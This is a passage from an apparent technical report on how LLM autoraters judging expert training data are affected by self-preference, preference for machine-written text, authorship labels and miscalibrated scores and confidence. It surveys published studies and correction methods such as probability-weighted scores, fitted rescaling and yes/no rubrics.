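One proposed cause is that models favour text they recognise as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the models' overall self-preference ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The other two benchmarks showed a smaller difference in the same direction. These results fit the proposed cause, but a model may also be more likely to claim an answer as its own because it already rates that answer highly.

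Another possible cause is familiarity, which researchers measure with *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the model. A model writes by choosing likely words, so it usually assigns low perplexity to its own text.

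Familiarity may contribute to self-preference, but it doesn't seem to account for the preference on code. If familiarity were the whole explanation, an autorater would treat its own text and another model's alike when both were equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues compared answers within the most predictable quarter, and the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where there was little self-preference left to explain. The less predictable quarters held too few of the models' own answers for a useful comparison.

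Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed all differences in wording. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model select the 20 most useful for a story. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The models then graded all the selections without being told which model had made each one.

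Seven of the ten models graded their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on a 7-point scale, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and left out two models that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then practically zero.

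They take this as evidence against the familiarity theory, since each model's own selections should have seemed the most familiar to it. But the experiment removed the wording that perplexity mostly reflects, so it's a weak test of that theory. The average can also be zero if some models favor their own selections and others do the opposite, and Chae and colleagues did find large differences between models.

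### Shared training data

A model can also favour text by another model trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then asked the three larger models to choose between the students' answers.

Li and colleagues' *preference leakage score* compares how two autoraters treat the same students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that student's answers 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above that. The score is the average of this 20% and the equivalent result for Gemini and its own student.

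For Qwen-2.5-14B students, the score was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, about what would result if each autorater preferred its own student 64% of the time and the other autorater preferred that student 36% of the time. The score was 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score can't detect a bias that the two share. If they have similar preferences, both may favour each other's students as much as their own.

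Leakage increased with the share of model-written training data and was worst for the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features such as formatting. The autoraters were also poor at recognising their student models' outputs, which suggests that this kind of favouritism doesn't depend on recognition.

Self-preference could mislead a developer who buys expert data. If some contributors secretly drafted their answers with GPT, a model trained on those answers may get higher scores from a GPT autorater only because it has picked up GPT's habits. The developer could then conclude that the data taught the model expert skills.

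### Authorship labels

Telling an autorater who wrote something can also change the score it gives. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues used pairs of selections that the autorater had rated almost equally, one made by the autorater and one by another model. The autorater then graded each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model".

The models scored work an average of 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. All ten models showed this effect. Six raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

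The effect was smaller when the models graded research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

Popov put the supposed author in the filename instead, for example "Document_from_Claude.md". Autoraters did not consistently favor their own names on four texts that Popov had written. Compared with the names of rival models, an autorater's own name changed the average score by between −0.10 and +0.05 points out of 10. But the effects on single documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one text 0.56 points less under Claude's name than under a rival's, and another 0.75 points more.

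On the 90 model-written texts, files with a person's name scored about 0.1 points higher than identical files with a model's name. The prompts may explain why this differs from Chae and colleagues' results. "Your own selection" refers explicitly to the model's own choice, while a model that reads "Claude" in a filename has to connect the name with itself.

Neither study tested how an autorater compares an answer labelled as its own with one labelled as an expert's. An autorater makes this comparison if it solves a problem without seeing the expert's answer and then, in the same conversation, decides which of the two is right. The expert label could counteract any preference for its own answer, since Brown and colleagues found that autoraters often defer to a claimed expert.

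### What reduces self-preference

The easiest precaution is to withhold authorship. A fresh copy of the model, or a different model, can compare the two answers without being told which one the expert wrote. Filenames and other metadata that could reveal the author should also be removed. An autorater may still recognise the text or find it familiar.

Rewording is also meant to remove those cues. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced the self-preference score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms also reduced self-preference. But when they made the styles of the two answers more thoroughly alike, self-preference returned. They attribute this to models' ability to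 recognise their own work by its meaning as well as its wording.

Weak judging may also be part of the explanation. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to a reproduction of this experiment, only one of three models still favoured its own worse answers over other models' worse answers. Disguising the author can't help an autorater that can't identify the right answer. Rewriting expert work also risks adding flaws that the expert didn't introduce. For example, paraphrasing "natural logarithm" as "logarithm" would make the infusion problem ambiguous.

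Self-preference also depends on how a developer asks for the verdict. Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when autoraters chose between two answers than when they scored answers separately or applied a rubric. Yang and colleagues had models with a marked bias compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

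More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that thinking step by step reduced it in some models but increased it in the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from raising GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6.

An autorater from another family avoids the most direct form of the bias. A different model from the same family isn't enough, because GPT-5 passed about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's failed solutions on LiveCodeBench, roughly 12 times its rate for unrelated models. A panel is a partial remedy, since a vote among models from five developers reduced the ratio on GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2.

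A supplier of expert data may not know which chatbot, if any, a contributor has used, so it can't always choose an unrelated autorater. It can at least measure the risk by planting the same errors in items drafted by several models and comparing how often the autorater catches them. If the autorater misses more errors in its own family's drafts, the supplier has found a bias that matters for its data. If the miss rate is the same for every model's drafts, the supplier needs a better autorater, and hiding the author's identity won't help.

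## When autoraters mark down expert writing

*Machine-text preference* is an autorater's tendency to grade model-written text above human writing of equal or better quality. Switching to a model from another family can help with self-preference, where an autorater favours its own output, but not if language models in general prefer model-written text. Machine-text preference matters more for expert data because the customer is paying for human writing, and an autorater with this bias marks it down relative to model-written text, which the contract forbids.

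An early experiment, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), had five models choose between a human-written description of a product, research paper or film and a description of the same item written by one of the five models. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. But the models chose other models' product descriptions almost as often (77.5% of the time) as their own (78.8%). Across all three kinds of text, models favoured their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The experiment would very probably have detected a 5-point difference.

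The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result is relevant to its business. The preference for machine-written text was also weaker for research paper abstracts, the texts closest to expert work. Models chose the machine-written abstract about 61% of the time, compared with 78% for product descriptions.

### LitReview Arena

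Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, tested autoraters on literature reviews, which take expertise to write. A literature review summarises the research on a topic and points out what remains to be done. They took topics from highly cited surveys of AI research and recruited 105 annotators with experience of writing AI papers. Each annotator compared pairs of drafts on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. For each pair, they decided which draft covered the literature better, supported its claims better, was better structured, suggested better research and was more useful overall. They could also call a tie or reject both drafts.

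Each of the about 3,000 judgments included a verdict on each of five questions, and the human drafts came first on all five. On overall usefulness, 904 comparisons between a model draft and a human draft had a clear winner, and the model draft won 208 of them (23%).

Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, then judged 500 of the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues turned both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about three times out of four. These are the ratings for overall usefulness:

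| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Qwen3's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The human drafts fell from first place to eighth, though Qwen3 still ranked them above those by GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

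Zhao and colleagues compare the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They report a correlation of 0.47. The ratings in the table give about 0.64, perhaps because the reported figure uses only the sample of 500 comparisons. Without the human drafts, the correlation in the table rises to 0.97, so a developer who had tested this autorater only on model-written drafts would have concluded that it ranked them almost exactly as experts do. Much of the published evidence on autoraters comes from such tests.

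A second model would often have made the same mistake. On overall usefulness, Qwen3 agreed with the experts 61% of the time, counting each tie as half right. It agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take the higher agreement between models as a sign that they share a bias toward fluent, well-formatted text. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, but only 56% of the time on research suggestions and on support for claims. On those two questions, an autorater's disagreement with an expert is weaker evidence that the autorater is wrong.

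### Showing the autorater what experts chose

Zhao and colleagues improved the autorater without retraining it. Their version, LitJudge, adds examples to the prompt: up to three earlier comparisons of drafts with a similar structure, up to three on similar topics, and up to three good research suggestions from human-written reviews. The comparisons include the experts' verdicts. They call this calibration. It changed the rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness as follows:

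| Autorater | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Choosing a stronger model helped about as much as adding examples to Qwen3. The same number of randomly chosen examples gave only about half of the full gain, raising Qwen3's correlation to 0.63. The improvement was largest for research suggestions (from 0.43 to 0.84) and smallest for coverage of the literature (from 0.55 to 0.58). In a small trial with biology reviews, the correlation for overall usefulness rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

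Zhao and colleagues don't report where LitJudge ranked the human drafts, but the correlations limit how far the drafts could have dropped. If the correlations cover the same ten authors, the human drafts dropped no lower than second place with a correlation of 0.98, but could have dropped as low as sixth with 0.79.

Human drafts usually won the comparisons, so the examples may simply have taught the autorater to favour drafts that look human. That would raise the correlation on this test without helping the autorater tell a good human draft from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues raise a related concern that an autorater adjusted to experts' preferences could favour familiar structures and fashionable topics.

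### When human readers also prefer the model

Sometimes the model-written text is better. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 answers by programming students, and three researchers scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing who wrote it. The feedback from o1 averaged 8.5. The assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two of the nine scored higher than o1.

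When o1 scored the same feedback, it gave the assistants lower marks than the researchers had and itself higher ones, which widened the gap. The order was therefore partly deserved, but the size of the gap was not. Because o1 was judging its own work, the study can't distinguish a bias toward its own writing from a bias toward machine-written text in general. Still, the main concern for a supplier of human work is the lower marks for the assistants.

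*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer to comparing human and model writing of equal quality. People and an autorater rated 100 human-written and 100 model-written short stories on 11 qualities, such as originality and fluency, with the source hidden. The human readers found little difference, rating the model-written stories an average of 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The autorater rated them 0.40 points higher. On overall creativity, though, the gap was about 0.1 points for both, partly because the autorater gave nearly every story top marks.

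The evidence from summaries is less certain because no human readers rated them. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine small models compared human and machine summaries of about 100 words each. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order was reversed. The models rarely chose the human summary, even when a model with only a billion parameters had written the other one. Length can't explain this, but the machine summaries may have been better.

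Human readers gave model-written Korean school essays higher marks than children's essays in Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*. Three students of Korean language and literature marked six essays by schoolchildren and 24 by models. The models' essays averaged 72 points out of 100 and the children's 53. Nearly half of the gap came from spelling and suitable register, two criteria on which the models got almost full marks. The children had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on both.

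These children aren't experts, and the readers had helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models. But the study shows that a rubric can favour machine text even without an autorater. If many of its points are for correct form, a polished answer can outscore a more original one.

### Changing only the style

To isolate the effect of style, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, divided equally between mathematics, programming and essays. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, adding grammatical errors, informal language or the phrasing of a non-native speaker. One informal solution told the reader "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models from 2024 graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style. The essays lost this many points on average:

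| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics the largest reported loss was 0.40 points, and in programming there was almost none. Style doesn't change a numerical answer such as 23 hours, but wording is part of an essay's argument, so some of the informal essays may have been less convincing. The researchers set one human score per question and did not have people mark each version, so this possibility can't be ruled out. They also did not test short answers, which are common in expert writing.

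Formatting can also affect autoraters' choices. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), autoraters and human readers chose between plain prose and text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five autoraters chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the human readers did. The comparison with human readers used only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

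Autoraters don't always grade model-written text generously. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored its own statistical reports for court cases an average of 0.05 lower than human evaluators did. It was much stricter about how well the reports explained the limits of their data, giving 0.75 where people gave 0.94. The study included no human-written reports, so GPT-5-mini might have marked those down even further.

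### Chatbot-written submissions

Chatbots produce some of the supposedly human work that autoraters check. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had been fired for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. Much of the work on these projects is rating ChatGPT's answers rather than writing expert items. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, reports that a New Scientist investigation also found that many paid AI trainers used chatbots for their tasks.

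None of these accounts gives the share of submissions affected. An older study, *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production*, estimated that 33% to 46% of 46 summaries were affected, according to Geeks Around Globe's *What If the AI You Use Was Trained on Fake Human Answers*. Those crowd workers were doing a routine writing task, and specialists may behave differently. Specialists have more to lose if a supplier removes them, but they also have more reason to use a chatbot when an item takes hours to write.

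Suppliers seem to have no reliable way to tell from the text alone whether a contractor used AI. Under instructions in an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI detectors, because detectors are unreliable, and may not use AI themselves. They look for repeated words, frequent em dashes and work finished very quickly. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors can still ask a chatbot to avoid the obvious signs, and some people use em dashes in their own writing.

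Evidence of how someone worked may be more useful. Mercor required one contributor in a 凤凰网 feature to install monitoring software on her computer. The company told Cox that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say how many cases it misses, which can't be worked out from the number of people it removes.

### Consequences for a data supplier

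Suppose a pharmacologist solves the infusion problem correctly in two lines, and another contributor pastes in a chatbot's answer with headings, full explanations and the wrong logarithm. An autorater that solves the problem without seeing either solution and then compares final answers should pass the first and flag the second, but one that reads the solutions and scores their quality might do the reverse.

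None of these studies gave terse, correct answers to an autorater that checks training data, so the claim that such answers get flagged is an inference. The style experiment suggests that the risk is small for calculations and larger for legal memos or treatment plans. If a memo deserves 8 out of 10 and loses 1.9 points for informal language, it scores about 6. A supplier that returns everything below 7 would send it back to the expert, even though it deserved to pass.

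The claim that *pasted answers pass* is also an inference, though a fairly safe one when the autorater scores quality. Having the autorater solve the problem blind doesn't fully prevent this, because a contributor who used the same model may have pasted in the same mistake. Requiring that questions stump a model gives some protection, because an answer pasted from that model would usually match the model's own attempt, so the question would look too easy.

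None of the studies followed contributors over time, so there is no direct evidence that experts learn to write like a model. But they have a clear incentive to do so if autoraters pass polished work and send plain work back. That would also put honest experts in a difficult position, because the habits that score well with the autorater could make a human reviewer suspect them of using a chatbot.

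Fang and colleagues found that the preference for a machine summary faded as its wording came closer to the human one. This suggests that *work that a model began* keeps its advantage if the expert only corrects a few facts, and loses much of it if the expert rewrites most of the text. It is unknown whether the same applies to rubrics. A model that drafts a rubric may also suggest criteria that are easy for models to meet, such as a clear structure or a complete list of caveats. An expert who reviews the criteria one at a time could reasonably approve each of them and still end up with a rubric that gives too few points for professional judgement.

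## Scores and confidence that do not match an expert's

An autorater can rank items in the same order as an expert but give them quite different scores. *Score calibration* is how closely the quality indicated by an autorater's score matches the quality indicated by the same score from an expert. *Confidence calibration* is how closely an autorater's stated certainty matches how often it is right. Both matter when a supplier sets a cut-off, such as accepting every item that scores at least 4 out of 5.

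Three faults affect an autorater's scores. With a *shift*, it scores every item too high or too low by about the same amount. With *compression*, its scores fall in a narrow range, so weak work scores too high and strong work too low. With a *ceiling*, it gives nearly everything full marks. A fourth fault, *overconfidence*, affects its stated confidence, which is higher than the rate at which it is right.

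### Ten items in the right order with the wrong scores

Suppose several pharmacologists score ten worked solutions from 1 to 5, and the supplier averages their scores. Three imaginary autoraters then score the same solutions:

| Item | Experts | With a shift | With compression | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
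| D | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| E | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| F | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| G | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| H | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| I | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| J | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Items scoring 4 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The autorater that shifts scores and the one that compresses them both rank the items exactly as the experts do, but both make errors when accepting or rejecting items. The first adds 0.8 to every score, so it wrongly accepts G and H, which make up half of the items it accepts. The second halves every score's distance from 3, so it rejects I and J, the only two items that the experts would accept.

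A supplier who knew about these faults could move the pass mark to 4.8 for the lenient autorater and 3.5 for the compressing one, and both would then accept the right items. No pass mark works for the autorater with a ceiling, because it gives items I and J the same score as item D.

### Lenient and strict autoraters

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five autoraters scored models' assessments of the risk of doing business with merchants. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored its own output 0.20 points higher than the experts did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own 1.14 points higher.

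*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference in the other direction. Machine learning experts read research plans written by models and marked whether each plan met the criteria in a rubric. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet marked the same criteria. The three models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' decisions that a plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their decisions that a plan met one. For one set of plans, the published rates imply that GPT-5-Thinking marked about 18% of the criteria as met, while the experts marked about 78%.

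An autorater this strict would send back most of the sound work it checked. But the experts may have been too generous. Goel and colleagues describe them as generally lenient because they counted a criterion as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. The study's standard grading prompt also required that the relevant part of the plan break none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified. Part of the gap may therefore come from the instructions.

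By contrast, smaller models in the same study were too lenient. Goel and colleagues prompted their small grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking any criteria, which made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's.

Autoraters can differ widely in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve autoraters on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which graders mark from 0 to 1,000. All twelve had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest marked 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. On American school essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the autoraters differed by 15% to 33%.

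### Compression and ceilings

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that every model it tested on student essays compressed its scores, spreading them less widely than human graders did. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human graders gave these scores to 85% and gave more 5s and 6s. The median model's scores were 0.62 times as spread out as the human ones.

The autoraters that marked the Brazilian essays gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. If autoraters compress the scores of expert data in the same way, they will look much like strict graders, because most expert items are good and would be scored too low.

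Chance can explain some of the pattern. An essay that a human grader happened to overrate is more likely to be in the top fifth, where a fairer score will look too low. Compression also isn't universal. On four sets of American essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* found clear compression in two, none in the third and the reverse in the fourth, a set of long narratives.

Shifts and compression often occur together. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Gemini scored the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels below the human labels and the strongest group 1.09 levels below. Adding a constant to every score would fix the average but still leave the strongest essays underrated.

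An autorater may also give a narrower range of scores because it gives less weight to something that people reward. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median model's scores had a correlation of 0.42. One group of underrated essays had a median length of 674 words, about twice the median for the whole sample. Stretching the models' scores over a wider range wouldn't remove this difference in what people and models reward.

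The autorater's scores hit an extreme ceiling in the creativity study by Tutone and colleagues. It gave all 100 stories written by five different models 5 out of 5 on six of the 11 qualities, including fluency, originality and overall creativity. Human readers' average scores for those six qualities were between 3.1 and 3.6. The autorater's creativity scores for the human-written stories averaged 4.90, which left almost no room to distinguish good stories from mediocre ones.

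### When a model encodes more than its score reports

A model can give an inaccurate score even when it has detected the quality of the work. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They also recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave a score.

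The models disagreed most with the experts on fluency. The median expert score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 25%. Both were usually too strict. The rubric may partly explain this, because it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Even so, both models' rankings of the summaries were somewhat similar to the experts'.

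Haldar and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' score from the activations. They trained it on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. The probe agreed with the experts better than the reported score did in seven of eight cases (four criteria for each of two models), the exception being Gemma's score for consistency. The two gains for relevance could be due to chance.

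The probe had an unfair advantage, since it had seen expert scores and could learn how generous the experts were. To test this, Haldar and colleagues trained another correction on the same expert scores, using only the probabilities that the model assigned to the scores from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement on fluency, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Reported score | Corrected using score probabilities | Probe on activations |
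|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Between 70% and 82% of the improvement therefore came from adjusting to the experts' scale, and the rest came from information that was in the activations but not in the score. The experiment doesn't show that the models used this information when scoring. A supplier can use activations only from a model it runs on its own hardware.

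### Stated confidence

If an autorater is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts that it calls 90% certain are right. A common way to measure this is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort verdicts into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

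Suppose an autorater gives 100 verdicts. It gives 60 of them at 95% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 70% confidence, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, had eight open-weight autoraters choose the better of two answers and state how confident they were. They also trained a probe to estimate from each autorater's activations how likely its verdict was to be right. These are the ranges of calibration error across the eight autoraters, in percentage points:

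| Test | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 7 to 21 | 2 to 12 |
| JudgeBench | 11 to 26 | 5 to 14 |
| RewardBench | 1 to 8 | 7 to 19 |

The autoraters' stated confidence was generally too high. It was close to their actual accuracy on RewardBench, mainly because that test is easier. One small autorater's confidence was off by 0.7 points on RewardBench and 26.3 on JudgeBench. A supplier who checked its confidence only on easy items would trust it far too much on hard ones. The probe's confidence, by contrast, was too low on RewardBench.

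Radharapu and colleagues also asked for the same verdict ten times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence, so an autorater that makes the same mistake every time would get a high score. The method helped some models and made others worse, at about ten times the cost.

A model's stated probabilities can be far off even when they are moderate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports 490 comparisons in which an autorater estimated the probability that the first answer was better. In the group where its estimates averaged 69%, the first answer was better only 46% of the time.

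Good calibration alone doesn't make an autorater useful. If 9% of items are wrong, an autorater that rates every item "91% likely to be sound" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones to check. This matters when a supplier uses the autorater's confidence to decide which items need a specialist.

### The probability-weighted score

One inexpensive repair uses the probabilities behind the score. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The *probability-weighted score* is their average:

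score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

The five probabilities are first rescaled to add up to 1. The weighted score can separate two solutions that would tie on their most likely score. Suppose an autorater would most likely give both solutions a 4. For one, the probabilities are 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, so the weighted score is 4.2. For the other, they are 40% for a 3 and 60% for a 4, so the weighted score is 3.6.

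This helps most when compression has pushed many items onto the same whole number, but it doesn't correct the compression itself or a shift. It also does little about a ceiling if the model puts nearly all its probability on 5. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) point out that many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Even when they do, the probability of the chosen answer often exceeds 99.9% if the model has to reply in a fixed data format.

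The probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence. In the 490 comparisons from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the average calibration error was 27 points for probabilities taken from the model's output and 12 points for probabilities it stated when asked.

### Fitting a correction on expert-scored items

If experts have scored some of the same items, a supplier can fit a rule that converts the autorater's scores to the experts' scale. In the ten-item example, the rule is "score − 0.8" for the lenient autorater and "2 × score − 3" for the compressing one. The second rule turns the 3.6 for item J back into 4.2.

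Real scores contain noise, so the rule is never this exact, and applying it can lower agreement with the experts. Haldar and colleagues tried *isotonic* fitting, which allows any conversion that doesn't reverse the order of two scores. It raised agreement on fluency from −0.42 to 0.29 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.29 for Qwen. But on the other three criteria, where the original scores were already reasonable, it lowered agreement in five of six cases, with the largest drop from 0.52 to 0.30. This is probably because, when scores are only loosely related to the experts', the safest prediction for most items is close to the experts' average, so the correction compresses the scores again.

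Another kind of correction applies to a whole batch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct an overall pass rate for an autorater's known errors. For checking data, the usual formula becomes:

share of items that are wrong = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The autorater in the first section's example flagged 345 of 1,000 items, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 30%. The formula recovers the true share of wrong items, (0.345 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 9%, but doesn't identify them. Small mistakes in the rates can also change the result considerably. If the supplier believed the false-flag rate was 32%, the estimate would drop to about 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds a margin of error that accounts for the limited number of human-labelled items.

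### Splitting the rubric into yes/no criteria

A score of 4 has no fixed meaning, so it seems sensible to replace it with a list of yes/no questions and count the answers. The research organisation RAND tested this and several other methods in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five:

- *Single rubric*: the autorater reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
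- *List of items*: it answers a separate yes/no question for each required element, and a program adds up the answers.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits a general rubric into weighted parts, and the autorater scores each part.
- *Metaprompting*: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *Prompt optimisation*: a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on model-written examples.

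The comparison used four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to advanced biology questions, and the records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the scale. The "split rubric" column gives the error with criteria decomposition for the first two datasets and with the list of items for the other two.

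| Dataset | Single rubric | Split rubric | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on every dataset, but yes/no questions helped smaller models with the biology answers, some of which required as many as 22 elements. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since there were only 48 answers.

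The reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points that RAND mainly credits to the single rubric mostly shows the benefit of a better model, because the weaker autoraters used for comparison also had a single rubric. The table is better evidence about the methods, but it may be unfair to prompt optimisation. With that method, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders, 18.8%, which suggests the new prompt had made them all give nearly the same scores.

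The study used older models without extended reasoning, and a current model may handle a long rubric even better. Average error also doesn't show whether an autorater scored too strictly, too leniently or in too narrow a range.

Splitting a rubric into yes/no criteria doesn't remove a shift in scores. The criteria in Goel and colleagues' study were already yes/no, and the autoraters still rejected most of what the experts accepted. A criterion such as "uses the natural logarithm of 10" leaves much less to interpretation than "explains how the time was calculated", which leaves open whether one line of working is enough.

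### Which changes to a rubric help

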